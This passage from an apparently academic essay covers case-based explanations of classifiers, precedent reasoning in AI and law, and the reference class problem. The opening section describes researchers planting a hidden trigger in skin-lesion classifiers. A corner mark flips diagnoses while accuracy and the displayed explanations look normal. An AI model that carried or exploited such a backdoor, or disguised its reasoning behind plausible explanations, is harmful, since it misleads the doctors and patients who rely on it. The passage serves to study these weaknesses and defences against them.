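Baniecki and Biecek also altered PIP-Net models that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, so that a small mark in a corner of the photograph reversed the output. In one version, the displayed prototypes were similar with and without the mark, so they didn't reveal why the output had changed. In the other, the mark also changed the displayed prototypes, which could then be convincing but irrelevant evidence for the new output, or even contradict it.

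With the strongest base network, the mark reversed the output for 91% of photographs in the first version and 97% in the second. Accuracy on unmarked photographs stayed close to 87.6% in both versions, so routine testing would not have revealed the problem. Looking through all the prototypes would not have revealed it either, because no picture in the collection used to illustrate them contained the mark. However, the alteration required access to the model's training, and the display sometimes revealed it by highlighting the mark.

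The similarity scores still added up to the output in these models, but the display could mislead because a patch's embedding also depends on pixels outside the patch. Ma and colleagues note that in deep convolutional networks, as in transformers, the embedding at one position may draw on the entire image. A box around the lesion's border shows where in the grid the match occurred, but the pixels that caused it may be in the corner of the photograph.

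Models that haven't been tampered with can also have this weakness. Ma and colleagues ran a standard test of how far small adversarial changes shift the location of a match. The shift was about 22% for ProtoViT and 24% for ProtoPNet. ProtoViT did much better on changes in match strength, at 3% against ProtoPNet's 24%.

### Attempts at repair

Contrastive pretraining responds most directly to Hoffmann and colleagues, because it trains the network to ignore differences that people ignore. PIP-Net's purer prototypes suggest that this helps with ordinary images. It did not protect the altered lesion models, which were also PIP-Nets. However, PIP-Net has no projection step, so it is safe from the particular substitution that put cars into ProtoViT.

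PIP-Net is also supposed to abstain when an image contains none of its prototypes. This would be an advantage over a search for the ten nearest lesions, which returns ten lesions for any image. In Nauta and colleagues' tests, a model trained on cats and dogs accepted only 0.9% of car photographs as familiar. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce such results with their medical models, which accepted about 65% of bird photographs as skin lesions or bone X-rays and never abstained.

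People can also correct prototypes by hand. If a hospital found a PIP-Net prototype that responded to rulers, it could set that prototype's weights to zero and remove the shortcut. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often find PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning, and describes a system, YoursProtoP, that interactively adjusts prototypes to suit the user. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that ProtoPDebug, an earlier method based on human feedback, might help against manipulation. However, reviewers can only remove faults they can see, and a well-disguised trigger never appears among the patches they review.

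Several recent designs deal with narrower faults:

- *ProtoMask* (2025) uses image segmentation to confine each prototype to one part of the object, which should limit the effect of the rest of the photograph. It still produces many duplicate prototypes, and some of its segments cover most of the object.
- *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) addresses the tendency of prototypes to crowd onto the single most telling region of an image. It argues that penalties for crowding are not enough and that the embedding space itself needs a different geometry.
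- *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) lets a prototype be an irregular set of small patches, because features such as horns and facial markings don't fit in a rectangle.
- *Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects prototypes that look more like the input. On two formulas that approximate human judgements of visual similarity, it did 17% better on average than ProtoPFormer, the best of its rivals.

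More lifelike matches make an explanation more plausible, but the disguised lesion model also displayed plausible matches. Goodman's argument about similarity suggests that it would be more informative to know which respects a match depends on. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds this kind of information to ProtoPNet's matches. Baniecki and Biecek mention newer work by Pach and colleagues that separates colour from other visual features, so a user could tell when a blue bird had matched a stored patch only because both were blue.

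Baniecki and Biecek lean towards concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as "irregular border", and then use those features to classify the image. A doctor can check a named feature against the photograph, and nobody can secretly replace it with an unrelated image, such as a headlight. But Baniecki and Biecek knew of no research on whether a hidden trigger could also fool these models. In their original form, the models also need people to label every feature in the training data, and their explanations don't show past cases.

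## Precedent as courts use it

A named feature such as "irregular border" has a direction, because the more irregular the border, the more it counts towards "malignant". Distance does not reflect this, so a stored lesion with a slightly smoother border than the patient's is as near as one with a slightly rougher border. Lawyers who compare a new case with an old one argue mostly about direction, and researchers in AI and law have built formal models of these arguments.

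Most recent work on explanation uses a model by the philosopher John Horty. In this model, a past decision binds a new case if every feature of the new case supports the same outcome at least as strongly as it did in the past case.

### Binding and distinguishing

Suppose a bank granted a loan to someone with an income of $40,000, debts of $10,000 and two years in work. Higher income, lower debts and more years in work all favour granting a loan. A new applicant has an income of $45,000, debts of $8,000 and three years in work. She is at least as strong as the first applicant on every feature, so if he deserved a loan, she does too. The earlier decision is a binding precedent that "forces" the outcome of her case.

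In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) give the general definition. Write v ≤ₛ w if the value w favours outcome s at least as strongly as v does. A precedent with facts P and outcome s binds a new case with facts F if

P(d) ≤ₛ F(d) for every feature d.

Suppose the new applicant's debts are 12 instead of 8. The precedent no longer binds, because the bank can point out that she owes more than the first applicant did. This is called distinguishing the precedent. As far as this precedent goes, the bank may then approve or refuse her.

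Whether a precedent binds a new case has little to do with how close the two cases are. The precedent binds the case of someone with an income of 400, no debts and 30 years in work, who is very far from the first applicant. It doesn't bind the case of someone who differs from the first applicant only in having debts of 10.1. Changing the units doesn't affect which precedents bind either, because measuring debts in cents can't change who owes more. By contrast, tripling one entry of an embedding can change which stored cases are nearest.

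The drawback is that many cases remain open. Van Woerkom and colleagues consider judgments of whether someone is likely to reoffend, based on age and number of prior offences, where youth and more offences both favour "high risk". They prove that no finite store of precedents can bind every possible case. For example, if someone is older than everybody in the store judged "high risk" and has more prior offences than everybody judged "low risk", no precedent binds their case in either direction.

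The more features used to describe cases, the easier it is to distinguish a precedent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) counts 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible case descriptions in a model of trade secrets law with 26 yes-or-no factors, so a lawyer can nearly always find a difference between a precedent and the current case. The paper proposes comparing precedents one issue at a time, such as whether the owner tried to keep the information secret. No issue in the model depends directly on more than five yes-or-no items, so at most 32 decisions would settle any one issue.

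Precedents can also conflict. Suppose the bank refused someone with an income of 50, debts of 9 and four years in work. He was stronger on every feature than the first applicant, who got a loan. A new applicant with an income of 45, debts of 9.5 and three years in work falls between the two, so the first precedent forces "grant" and the second forces "refuse". The facts alone don't settle such a case, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) notes of a similar example. Courts can also look at which court made each decision. A hospital could likewise rank a diagnosis from a biopsy above one from a quick look, if its case store recorded how each diagnosis was made.

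### A dispute about the best precedent

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, used Horty's model to explain the outputs of machine learning systems. Their method, later called AF-CBA ("a fortiori case-based argumentation"), treats the training data as decided cases and the system's output as a decision to be defended. It needs the direction of each feature, which they estimated from the feature's correlation with the outcome, but not access to the system itself.

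Suppose the bank's model outputs "grant" for the applicant with an income of 45, debts of 12 and three years in work. The dispute might go as follows:

1. The defender cites a best precedent, meaning a stored case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. Here it is the loan granted at income 40, debts 10 and two years in work.
2. The critic distinguishes it, because the new applicant has higher debts.
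3. The defender replies that her higher income compensates for the higher debts.
4. The critic cites a counterexample, an applicant with an income of 42, debts of 11 and four years in work whom the bank refused.
5. The defender answers that anyone who accepts the reply in step 3 should treat the precedent as if the bank had granted that loan at income 45 and debts 12. This altered precedent binds the new case, so the counterexample loses its force.

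The critic can raise no further objections, and the explanation is the full set of objections and replies. A loan officer learns that the debts are the weak point and that the output depends on the assumption that income makes up for them, which she may not accept. She could not have learned this from a list of ten similar applicants, nine of whom got loans.

However, the defender always wins, because the rules let the defender reply that a difference doesn't matter without naming anything that compensates for it. If the applicant had an income of 40, debts of 12 and two years in work, this empty reply would be the only one available, and it would be enough. Winning the dispute is therefore no evidence that the output is correct. How much the reader has to accept does matter, and it depends on the precedents. If a precedent binds, she has to accept only that precedent. If no precedent binds,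 she must also accept the compensations. If a precedent forces the opposite outcome, she must accept a contradiction in the store. In tests on 1,500 cases from three data sets, Prakken and Ratsma found only one case in which every best precedent needed the empty reply.

The basic method also doesn't explain why income should compensate for debts, so someone has to supply that knowledge. In trade secrets law, a precedent might involve a defendant who deceived the owner, while the new defendant bribed an employee. A lawyer can argue that the difference is unimportant because both are dishonest ways to get a secret. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025) look for such knowledge in the data by identifying sets of features that matter more for the outcome than other sets. Experts can then challenge or change these preferences.

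There may also be too many precedents to choose from. On the full data sets, Prakken and Ratsma found averages of 77 to 106 best precedents per case, which makes the choice of one rather arbitrary. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues suggest taking the precedents with the fewest relevant differences and, among those, the ones with the most features identical to those of the new case. This reduced the averages to between 2 and 6.

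Prakken and Ratsma say that the method justifies an output without showing how the model reached it. The method produces the same dispute for two models that give the same output, even if they work in different ways, so it would fail the model randomisation test. Calling the result a justification avoids most of Dodge's soundness objection, but a bank that presented it as the model's reasoning would mislead its customers.

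### The precedents that judges and networks use

Valvoda and Cotterell compared judges with networks that read the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predict which articles of the human rights convention the court will find breached. They also sorted the precedents by how judges use them, counting a precedent as "applied" if the new case had the same outcome and as "distinguished" if it had the opposite one.

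The correlation of 0.18 reported earlier between influence and judges' precedents is for applied precedents in which the court had found a breach. The same network's correlation was 0.027 for applied precedents in which the court had found no breach, and slightly negative for distinguished precedents. Distinguishing a precedent requires seeing why two apparently similar cases deserve different outcomes, and Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that these networks can't do this.

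The correlation of 0.18 covers all the earlier cases in which lawyers had claimed breaches of the same articles, not just those that judges cited, because in principle they all bind the court. For precedents that judges had actually cited, no correlation was above 0.013. This partly reflects how rare such citations are. Judges cited only 2,012 applied precedents with a breach, compared with 643,377 in the broader group, so even a network whose influence scores put every cited precedent first would have a rank correlation below 0.1. Influence estimates for deep networks are also unreliable, which could have lowered all the figures.

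Valvoda and Cotterell also sorted the precedents again, using the outcome the network had predicted instead of the one the court had reached. If the networks relied on precedents that support their own outputs, the correlations should have risen, but they fell to 0.032 or less. An explanation that cites supporting precedents, as a lawyer would, is therefore unlikely to describe how these networks work.

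### How often real data break the rule

Horty's model works best when stronger cases never get worse outcomes. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) measures how far six data sets are from this ideal. The last column shows the smallest share of cases whose deletion would remove every conflict.

| Data set | Outcome | Cases | Share to delete |
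|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Whether an online payment was fraudulent | 6,000 | 0% |
| Admission | Whether a master's programme accepted an applicant | 500 | 3.2% |
| Churn | Whether a telephone customer left | 7,032 | 8.4% |
| No-shows | Whether a patient missed an appointment | 6,000 | 14.9% |
| SCOTUS | How the US Supreme Court decided | 6,000 | 16.8% |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffended | 6,000 | 21.1% |

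Many more cases are involved in conflicts than would have to be deleted to remove them, because one exceptional case can conflict with hundreds of ordinary ones. Prakken and Ratsma found that deleting about 11% of the customers in the Churn data would have removed every conflict, but only 48% of the customers were free of conflicts. In a random sample of 500 customers, 84% were. Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because a larger store has more pairs of cases that can conflict.

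A conflict isn't necessarily a mistake, because most of the outcomes in the table are events rather than decisions. Horty's model was designed for decisions, and judges who treat a stronger case worse than a weaker one should explain why. Events often lack the regularity the model assumes, and a defendant with every advantage may still reoffend.

This limits what a reader can learn from a binding precedent. On the Admission data, Prakken and Ratsma found a precedent with no relevant differences for 95% of a model's correct outputs, but also for 69% of its incorrect ones. On the full Churn data the figures were 97% and 94%, so finding such a precedent was almost no evidence that the output was correct. Conflicts between precedents were more informative, so a warning about them would be useful. The best model for the Churn data scored 0.89 on customers whose precedents did not conflict and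 0.72 on the others, on a scale from 0 to 1 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms.

COMPAS is also the name of the commercial program that scored those defendants' risk of reoffending. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the program's own scores follow the rule, using 11,671 assessments from Florida that the news organisation ProPublica published. Only 0% to 14% of the assessments were consistent with the rest, depending on the type of score and how the researchers set the directions.

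They think the main cause is missing features. The program also uses information, such as drug problems and education, that the published data lack. Suppose a 30-year-old man with one prior offence gets a risk score of 5, while a 25-year-old with two gets 4. These scores break the rule if we look only at the recorded features, but the older man may have a serious drug problem. Similarly, the lesion photographs didn't show how fast a lesion had grown.

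The program also recommends a level of supervision, based mainly on risk scores that the published data do include. These recommendations were 100% consistent when the directions were set by hand and the risk scores were on the program's 1-to-10 scale. Consistency fell to 22% when a linear regression set the directions instead, so a wrong direction can make a consistent system look inconsistent. The analysis also uncovered errors in how the data set converts raw scores to the 1-to-10 scale, which earlier studies seem to have missed.

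### Features without a fixed direction

Some features don't have a single direction. For example, both very high and very low blood pressure can be signs of illness. A feature's direction may also depend on other features. In an example that van Woerkom and colleagues borrow, rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. In Horty's model, each feature counts separately, so a hot, rainy day would rank as the worst of all.

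The lesion screen can't use the model as it stands. A brighter pixel doesn't in general favour either diagnosis. A developer could calculate whether each entry of an embedding tends to rise or fall with malignancy, but an objection that entry 212 is too low would mean nothing to a doctor. Someone would first have to turn each photograph into named, ordered features, such as the lesion's width and the irregularity of its border. Any mistakes in those measurements would then carry over into the dispute.

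### When the training labels are missing

AF-CBA needs the training data, which a company may keep secret or a police force may restrict for privacy reasons. Peters and colleagues tried using the model's earlier outputs as precedents instead. They trained a model on half of the Churn data, ran it on the other half, and stored each customer from that half as a precedent, with the model's output as the label. These precedents had fewer conflicts than precedents with the true labels, probably because the model tends to give exceptional customers the output that their features suggest.

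These precedents are better evidence about the model, since they show how it treated stronger and weaker cases, but worse evidence that the output is correct. If a bank's model wrongly refused every applicant with less than five years in work, its earlier refusals would serve as precedents for the later ones. Peters and colleagues argue that users must always know when a store contains earlier outputs instead of observed outcomes.

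### Letting the dispute decide

There is no gap between the dispute and the model if the dispute itself produces the output. Peters, Bex and Prakken tried this in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026). They no longer let the defender dismiss a difference without a reason. Better features could compensate for worse ones only if they were sufficiently more important, according to scores from a separate model. Their program tried to defend each outcome. If it could defend only one, it output that one, and otherwise it output the more common outcome in the data.

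On the COMPAS data, the method could justify both outcomes in 86% or 97% of cases, depending on how the preferences between features were derived. Its accuracy was 66% to 67%, compared with 66% for always choosing the more common outcome. It did much better when it could justify only one outcome. On the Churn data, one version was right in about 95% of such cases, slightly more often than a random forest (a standard model that combines many decision trees), but these cases made up only 19% of the total.

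The explanations are faithful because the disputes produce the outputs, except where the program falls back on the more common outcome. But the importance scores come from a model that a reader can't easily inspect, and the disputes can be long, with more than 70 branches on average on the COMPAS data. Peters and colleagues call for user studies on when people can follow such explanations.

### Weighing conflicting precedents

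When precedents support both outcomes, one option is to give more weight to those with more support in the store. In their 2023 paper, Peters and colleagues call this a precedent's authoritativeness, α. Let n₊ be the number of stored cases that are at least as strong as the precedent and had the same outcome, including the precedent itself. Let n₋ be the number that are at least as strong but had the opposite outcome. The simplest version is

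α = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋).

Another version multiplies this by n₊/N, where N is the number of cases in the store, so that a precedent with few supporting cases counts for less. When either version of α was used as an extra criterion for choosing the best precedents in the COMPAS data, the number of best precedents that forced the opposite outcome, summed over all cases, fell from 492,176 to zero.

The conflicting cases are still in the store, but they no longer appear in the dispute. That makes the explanation tidier, though a loan officer might have wanted to know about the stronger applicant whom the bank refused. Horty's rule relies on the claim that cases like this always get a certain outcome. Authoritativeness also weakens "always" to "usually", as Peters and colleagues acknowledge, and α measures how usual the outcome is.

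For example, two precedents bind the case of the applicant with an income of 45, debts of 8 and three years in work. The first is a loan granted at income 40, debts 10 and two years in work. Suppose three stored applicants at least that strong got loans and one didn't, so α is 0.75. The second is a loan granted at income 44, debts 8.5 and three years in work. Two stored applicants were at least that strong and both got loans, so α is 1. She belongs to both groups. The simple formula ranks the second precedent higher, while the version that accounts for the size of the store ranks the first higher.

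## The reference class problem

The loan applicant belongs to two groups with different success rates, and the bank's choice of formula determines which group's rate it uses. When someone takes the observed frequency of an outcome in a group as one individual's probability of that outcome, the group is called a reference class. The reference class problem is that an individual belongs to many such classes, and usually nothing in the data shows which one to use.

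Suppose the patient with the skin lesion is 62, and she tells her doctor that the lesion has changed in the past year. The hospital's records include both kinds of fact for every stored lesion:

| Stored lesions | Number | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 95% |
| From patients over 60 | 4,000 | 88% |
| Changed in the past year | 150 | 74% |
| From patients over 60 and changed in the past year | 20 | 60% |
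| The ten nearest to hers | 10 | 90% |

Each row is true, and each gives a different chance that her lesion is benign. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the problem as one that arises when an individual belongs to two classes with different frequencies and neither class contains the other. The classes in the second and third rows are such a pair. The logician John Venn discussed the problem in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the best-known rule for solving it in 1949.

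### Seven earlier smuggling trips

In *United States v. Shonubi*, a prison sentence depended on the choice of reference class. Buchholz (2023) recounts the facts in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*. In December 1991, officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin. Evidence at his trial showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips. The sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total amount of heroin from all eight trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried on the first seven.

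The court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms. A higher court vacated the judgment because the estimate lacked "specific evidence". The second estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips.

Multiplying by eight uses a class with one member, Shonubi himself. The second estimate uses a larger class, but the court could also have chosen all smugglers at that airport, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or smugglers in general. Shonubi's day job was collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge, so he also belonged to the class of toll collectors, who presumably carry no heroin. People could reasonably believe beforehand that being a Nigerian drug courier was relevant and the day job wasn't, as Franklin (2010) points out in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class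 Problem*, but that belief doesn't come from the 117 records.

Another difficulty is that the 117 had all been caught, while Shonubi had got through seven times. If officers catch people with large amounts more easily, the 117 carried more than a typical smuggler who gets through. A case store can have the same fault if it contains mainly lesions that worried a doctor enough to photograph them.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

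Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* splits this rule into two principles. If an individual belongs to a class whose frequency you know, you have a reason to take that frequency as the individual's probability. You lose that reason if you learn that the frequency is different in a narrower class that also includes the individual. For the patient, 88% replaces 95%, and 60% then replaces 88%.

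But the 60% figure comes from only 20 lesions, 12 of them benign. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%. Narrower classes contain fewer cases, so their frequencies are less certain. Reichenbach didn't say how much uncertainty is too much. The philosopher Alan Hájek considers "reliable" too vague to repair. Buchholz partly disagrees, and suggests that when the aim is prediction, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions.

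If the doctor decides that 20 lesions are too few, she is left with 88% for patients over 60 and 74% for lesions that had changed. Neither class is narrower in the relevant sense, because neither contains the other. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in this situation, which doesn't help a doctor who has to decide today whether to order a biopsy.

The rule also needs some restriction on what counts as a class. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a patient named Eric who has jaundice. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, the probability that Eric has it should be 80%. But Eric also belongs to the class consisting of himself and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. This class is narrower than that of all jaundiced patients, it may be large, and the frequency of hepatitis in it is close to zero. Anyone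 can build a class like this for any individual and get almost any probability.

Banning classes defined with "or" would exclude Eric's, but also some useful ones. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease found in two populations, Jews of Eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. A doctor might know only that it affects 2% of babies in the two populations combined. Under the ban, she couldn't use that figure for a baby from either one.

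### The broadest homogeneous class

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed starting from the other end. Begin with the broadest class, A, and look for properties that are statistically relevant to the outcome B. A property C is relevant if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Salmon's rule is to divide the initial class by every relevant property and by no irrelevant ones. The individual's reference class is the resulting part that contains her. Salmon calls this part homogeneous because no further relevant property divides it. Under this rule, no one can narrow the class by an irrelevant property, such as whether a lesion was photographed on a Tuesday.

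In real data, though, almost any property makes a small difference to the observed frequency. If the hospital split the 4,000 lesions from patients over 60 by odd and even record numbers, it might find 87.6% benign in one half and 88.4% in the other. Nobody thinks record numbers matter, but Salmon's definition doesn't give the hospital a way to separate real differences from accidental ones.

Two features may also be relevant together although neither is relevant alone, as Franklin notes, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. Thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient allow over a billion complete descriptions, and a store of 20,000 lesions can contain examples of only a tiny fraction of them. Roth and Tolbert point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that true homogeneity is a condition on every possible way of dividing the data, so nobody can find, or even verify,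 a truly homogeneous class with finite data and computation.

Salmon also had a weaker notion, on which a class is homogeneous if it accounts for every property *known* to be relevant. A class can meet this standard, but the probability then depends on what the hospital happened to record. If the hospital had never asked patients about recent changes, the correct probability for this patient would be 88%.

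### Rules for classes that conflict

Henry Kyburg, another philosopher, extended Reichenbach's rule by replacing single frequencies with intervals. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes a program that applied his rules, which work roughly as follows:

1. If one class's interval lies inside the other's, the two classes agree, and you use the more precise interval.
2. If neither interval lies inside the other, the classes disagree. If one class contains the other, you use the narrower class.
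3. If the classes disagree and neither contains the other, you use neither and look for a third.

The first rule deals with classes we know very little about. Bacchus and colleagues imagine someone who knows that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. Reichenbach's rule seems to require the useless figure for magpies, whereas Kyburg's allows the figure for birds.

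However, correcting a single record can change the result abruptly. For the 150 lesions that had changed, the 95% confidence interval for the benign share is 66% to 80%. For the 20 that also came from patients over 60, it is 39% to 78%. Neither interval lies inside the other, so the method uses the narrower class, and the patient's probability is 39% to 78%. Suppose a second look at one of the 20 changes its diagnosis from malignant to benign. The intervals become 67% to 81% and 43% to 82%. The first now lies inside the second, so the method uses the broader class, and her probability becomes 67% to 81%, with a lower bound 28 percentage points higher than before.

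Thorn argues that Kyburg's condition also allows some inferences that it should block. Suppose exactly 70% of changed lesions are benign, and we know only that the share in a narrower class is between 69% and 100%. The rule gives 70%, which is doubtful because nearly all the values still possible for the narrower class are higher.

The third rule matters most, because most conflicts are between classes that merely overlap. Bacchus and colleagues use the example of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease develops in 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers, but there are no figures for people with both. They say Kyburg's system then gives Fred a probability of heart disease somewhere between 0 and 1. They object that Fred still needs guidance, and that a sensible method would combine the two figures.

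Thorn agrees that we can draw some conclusion in such cases. If 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and all we know about a dachshund is that it is both, he thinks it reasonable to put its chance of living to twelve between 40% and 60%. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* he defends the general view that overlapping classes can support a conclusion without data on the overlap.

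But for Fred, a figure between 9% and 15% could be badly wrong. Suppose 5% of all people get heart disease, so that both of his conditions raise the risk. If the two conditions are independent of each other, both among people who get heart disease and among people who don't, we can multiply the odds:

(5/95) × (0.15/0.85)/(5/95) × (0.09/0.91)/(5/95) ≈ 0.33

Odds of 0.33 are a probability of about 25%, well above either figure.

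Loui describes a different way to combine two classes within Kyburg's system. Pair each person with high cholesterol with each heavy smoker, and keep only the pairs in which both people get heart disease or neither does. The share of these pairs in which both get it is

(0.15 × 0.09) / (0.15 × 0.09 + 0.85 × 0.91) ≈ 0.017

So Fred's risk would be 1.7%, which is lower than the risk for smokers or people with high cholesterol in general. The calculation is the same as the previous one, except that it implicitly assumes half of all people get heart disease, so both conditions look protective. The two frequencies alone therefore can't determine Fred's risk. Any method of combining them adds assumptions about the rest of the population and how the conditions interact.

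### Alfred at the rodeo

Sometimes the counts settle the matter even when different reference classes give different probabilities. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert discuss a version of a well-known puzzle about people who sneak into a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten attendees were scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The probability that he paid is 1% based on everyone at the rodeo, 90% based on the scouts and 67% based on the Canadians. But he must have paid, because otherwise the 9 scouts and 2 Canadians who paid would be 11 different people, and only 10 people paid.

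With these numbers Alfred certainly paid, although the example is supposed to show that the evidence points in several directions. Nine of the payers were scouts and two were Canadians, but there were only ten payers. At least one payer must therefore be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. So none of the three frequencies is the right answer. Loui makes the general point that facts about how classes overlap can put limits on a frequency that nobody has measured.

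If 20 people paid instead of 10, the puzzle works again, because the counts fit whether or not Alfred paid. If he paid, the scouts and Canadians include 10 payers, and 10 other people paid. If he didn't, they include 11 payers, and 9 other people paid. The hospital's figures are like this version, since the totals for age and recent change don't limit what the patient's own diagnosis could be.

### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

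*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) considers a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer will estimate her original risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The other side will argue for a class that reflects her smoking or use of hormone supplements. Common sense would lead a jury to reject a class defined by handbags and sushi, which no competent lawyer would propose, but it is much less help in choosing between two plausible classes.

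Cheng's solution is to treat each class as a statistical model. A class that is too narrow is like an overfitted model, which follows accidents in the data and predicts new cases badly. A class that is too broad is like an underfitted one, which misses real differences. Statisticians already have formulas for balancing the two. The best known is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

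where p is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The model with the lowest score wins.

For example, one model gives all 150 changed lesions a 74% chance of being benign. A second model gives 60% to the 20 from patients over 60 and 76% to the other 130. The second fits better, which lowers its score by 2.18, but it estimates one more quantity, which raises its score by 2. Its score is therefore lower by 0.18, so the formula selects it, and the patient's probability of a benign lesion is 60%. Another common formula, the Bayesian information criterion, adds ln n for each quantity instead of 2. With n = 150 that is about 5, so this formula selects the simpler model, and her probability is 74%. I chose these numbers to be close, and with more data the formulas would often agree, but the example shows that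 someone who has to choose a class may also have to choose a formula.

Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, so his method can only compare classes that someone has already proposed. He thinks this is enough for a court, because each side proposes a class and the jury only has to decide which is better. That is reasonable for trials, but the lesion screen shows the doctor only one class, and nobody proposes another to compare it with.

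Franklin replied to Cheng that a simpler method would do, which is to use the class of cases that share all of the individual's features that are correlated with the outcome. In Shonubi's case, this class is Nigerian smugglers at that airport in that period, provided no other recorded feature is relevant. If the class is too small, Franklin falls back on broader ones, and then he faces the problem that Reichenbach could not solve. In his example, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Franklin says that what to conclude about Jones is an unsolved problem, and that the two sides may be left arguing about whether being a Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth.

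### Other interpretations of probability

Since the trouble comes from treating a frequency in a group as one person's probability, it is natural to look for a different account of what a probability is. Hájek argued in 2007 that this doesn't get rid of the problem. He went through the main alternatives and found a version of it in each:

- On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes that are favourable, so it depends on how we divide up the possibilities.
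- On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which some evidence supports a conclusion. The patient's age supports "benign" to one degree, and her age together with the recent change supports it to another.
- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a certain set-up to produce an outcome. Someone has to say which facts about the patient belong to the set-up.
- On the subjectivist interpretation, it is a rational person's degree of belief. If a rational person's beliefs should match known frequencies, she has to know which frequencies to match.

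Some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist who requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other doesn't have to choose a class. But this would allow a doctor to believe that the lesion is almost certainly benign, or almost certainly malignant, whatever the records contain. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should be guided by a probability. I find this persuasive for the lesion screen, since the purpose of showing past cases is to constrain what the doctor believes.

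Hájek then separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of an event really is, if it varies with the reference class. He thinks we can dissolve it by recognising that a probability always relates an event to a condition. The probability that the lesion is benign is 88% given that the patient is over 60, and 74% given that the lesion has changed. Both can be true, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. "The probability that it is benign" is incomplete without a condition, much as Goodman thought "similar" was incomplete on its own.

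Hájek concedes that we still face the epistemological problem of which of these probabilities should guide a decision. Taking account of everything you know doesn't settle it, because if the doctor lists everything she knows about this patient, no stored lesion will match the list, and there will be no frequency to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem by itself, because we still have to work out which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

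### The ten neighbours are a reference class

When the lesion screen shows that nine of the ten nearest lesions are benign, it has already chosen a reference class. Let S be the case store and d the distance between embeddings. The class is the set of the k members of S with the smallest distance d from the patient's lesion, and the share on the screen is

number of benign lesions in that set / k.

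A change to S, d or k can therefore change the class, and with it the apparent chance that the lesion is benign, even though the patient and the network's output stay the same. With k = 50 instead of 10, the count might be 47 out of 50, or 94%. With straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity, three of the ten neighbours might be different lesions, and the count might be seven out of ten. If the hospital added 5,000 photographs of harmless moles from a screening programme, some of them might displace the one malignant neighbour, and the count would be ten out of ten.

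Reichenbach's rule can help with the choice of k. If the distance measure stays the same, the ten nearest lesions are among the fifty nearest, so they form the narrower class, and the question is whether ten cases are enough. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten is very wide, from 60% to 98%. For 47 out of 50 it is 84% to 98%, which lies just inside the first interval, so the fifty would be the class to use under Kyburg's rules.

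Neither rule helps choose a distance formula. The ten nearest lesions by one formula will usually overlap with the ten nearest by another without being the same, and Reichenbach recommended making no judgement when classes overlap like this.

Franklin describes statistical methods that work like the lesion screen. They predict the value at a point by averaging the data nearby, and someone has to decide what counts as nearby. The usual way is cross-validation, which means leaving out stored cases, predicting them from the rest, and keeping the settings that predict best. A hospital could choose k and the distance this way, which would be much better than accepting the software's default. But the settings that predict best across 20,000 lesions, mostly ordinary moles, may be poor for a rare kind of melanoma.

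A neighbourhood is also harder to dispute than the classes lawyers argue about. Shonubi's lawyer could object to "Nigerian smugglers at this airport" because he could see what its members had in common and suggest a different class. The ten lesions have in common only that their embeddings are close to the patient's, and nobody can tell from this whether the class takes account of a relevant property.

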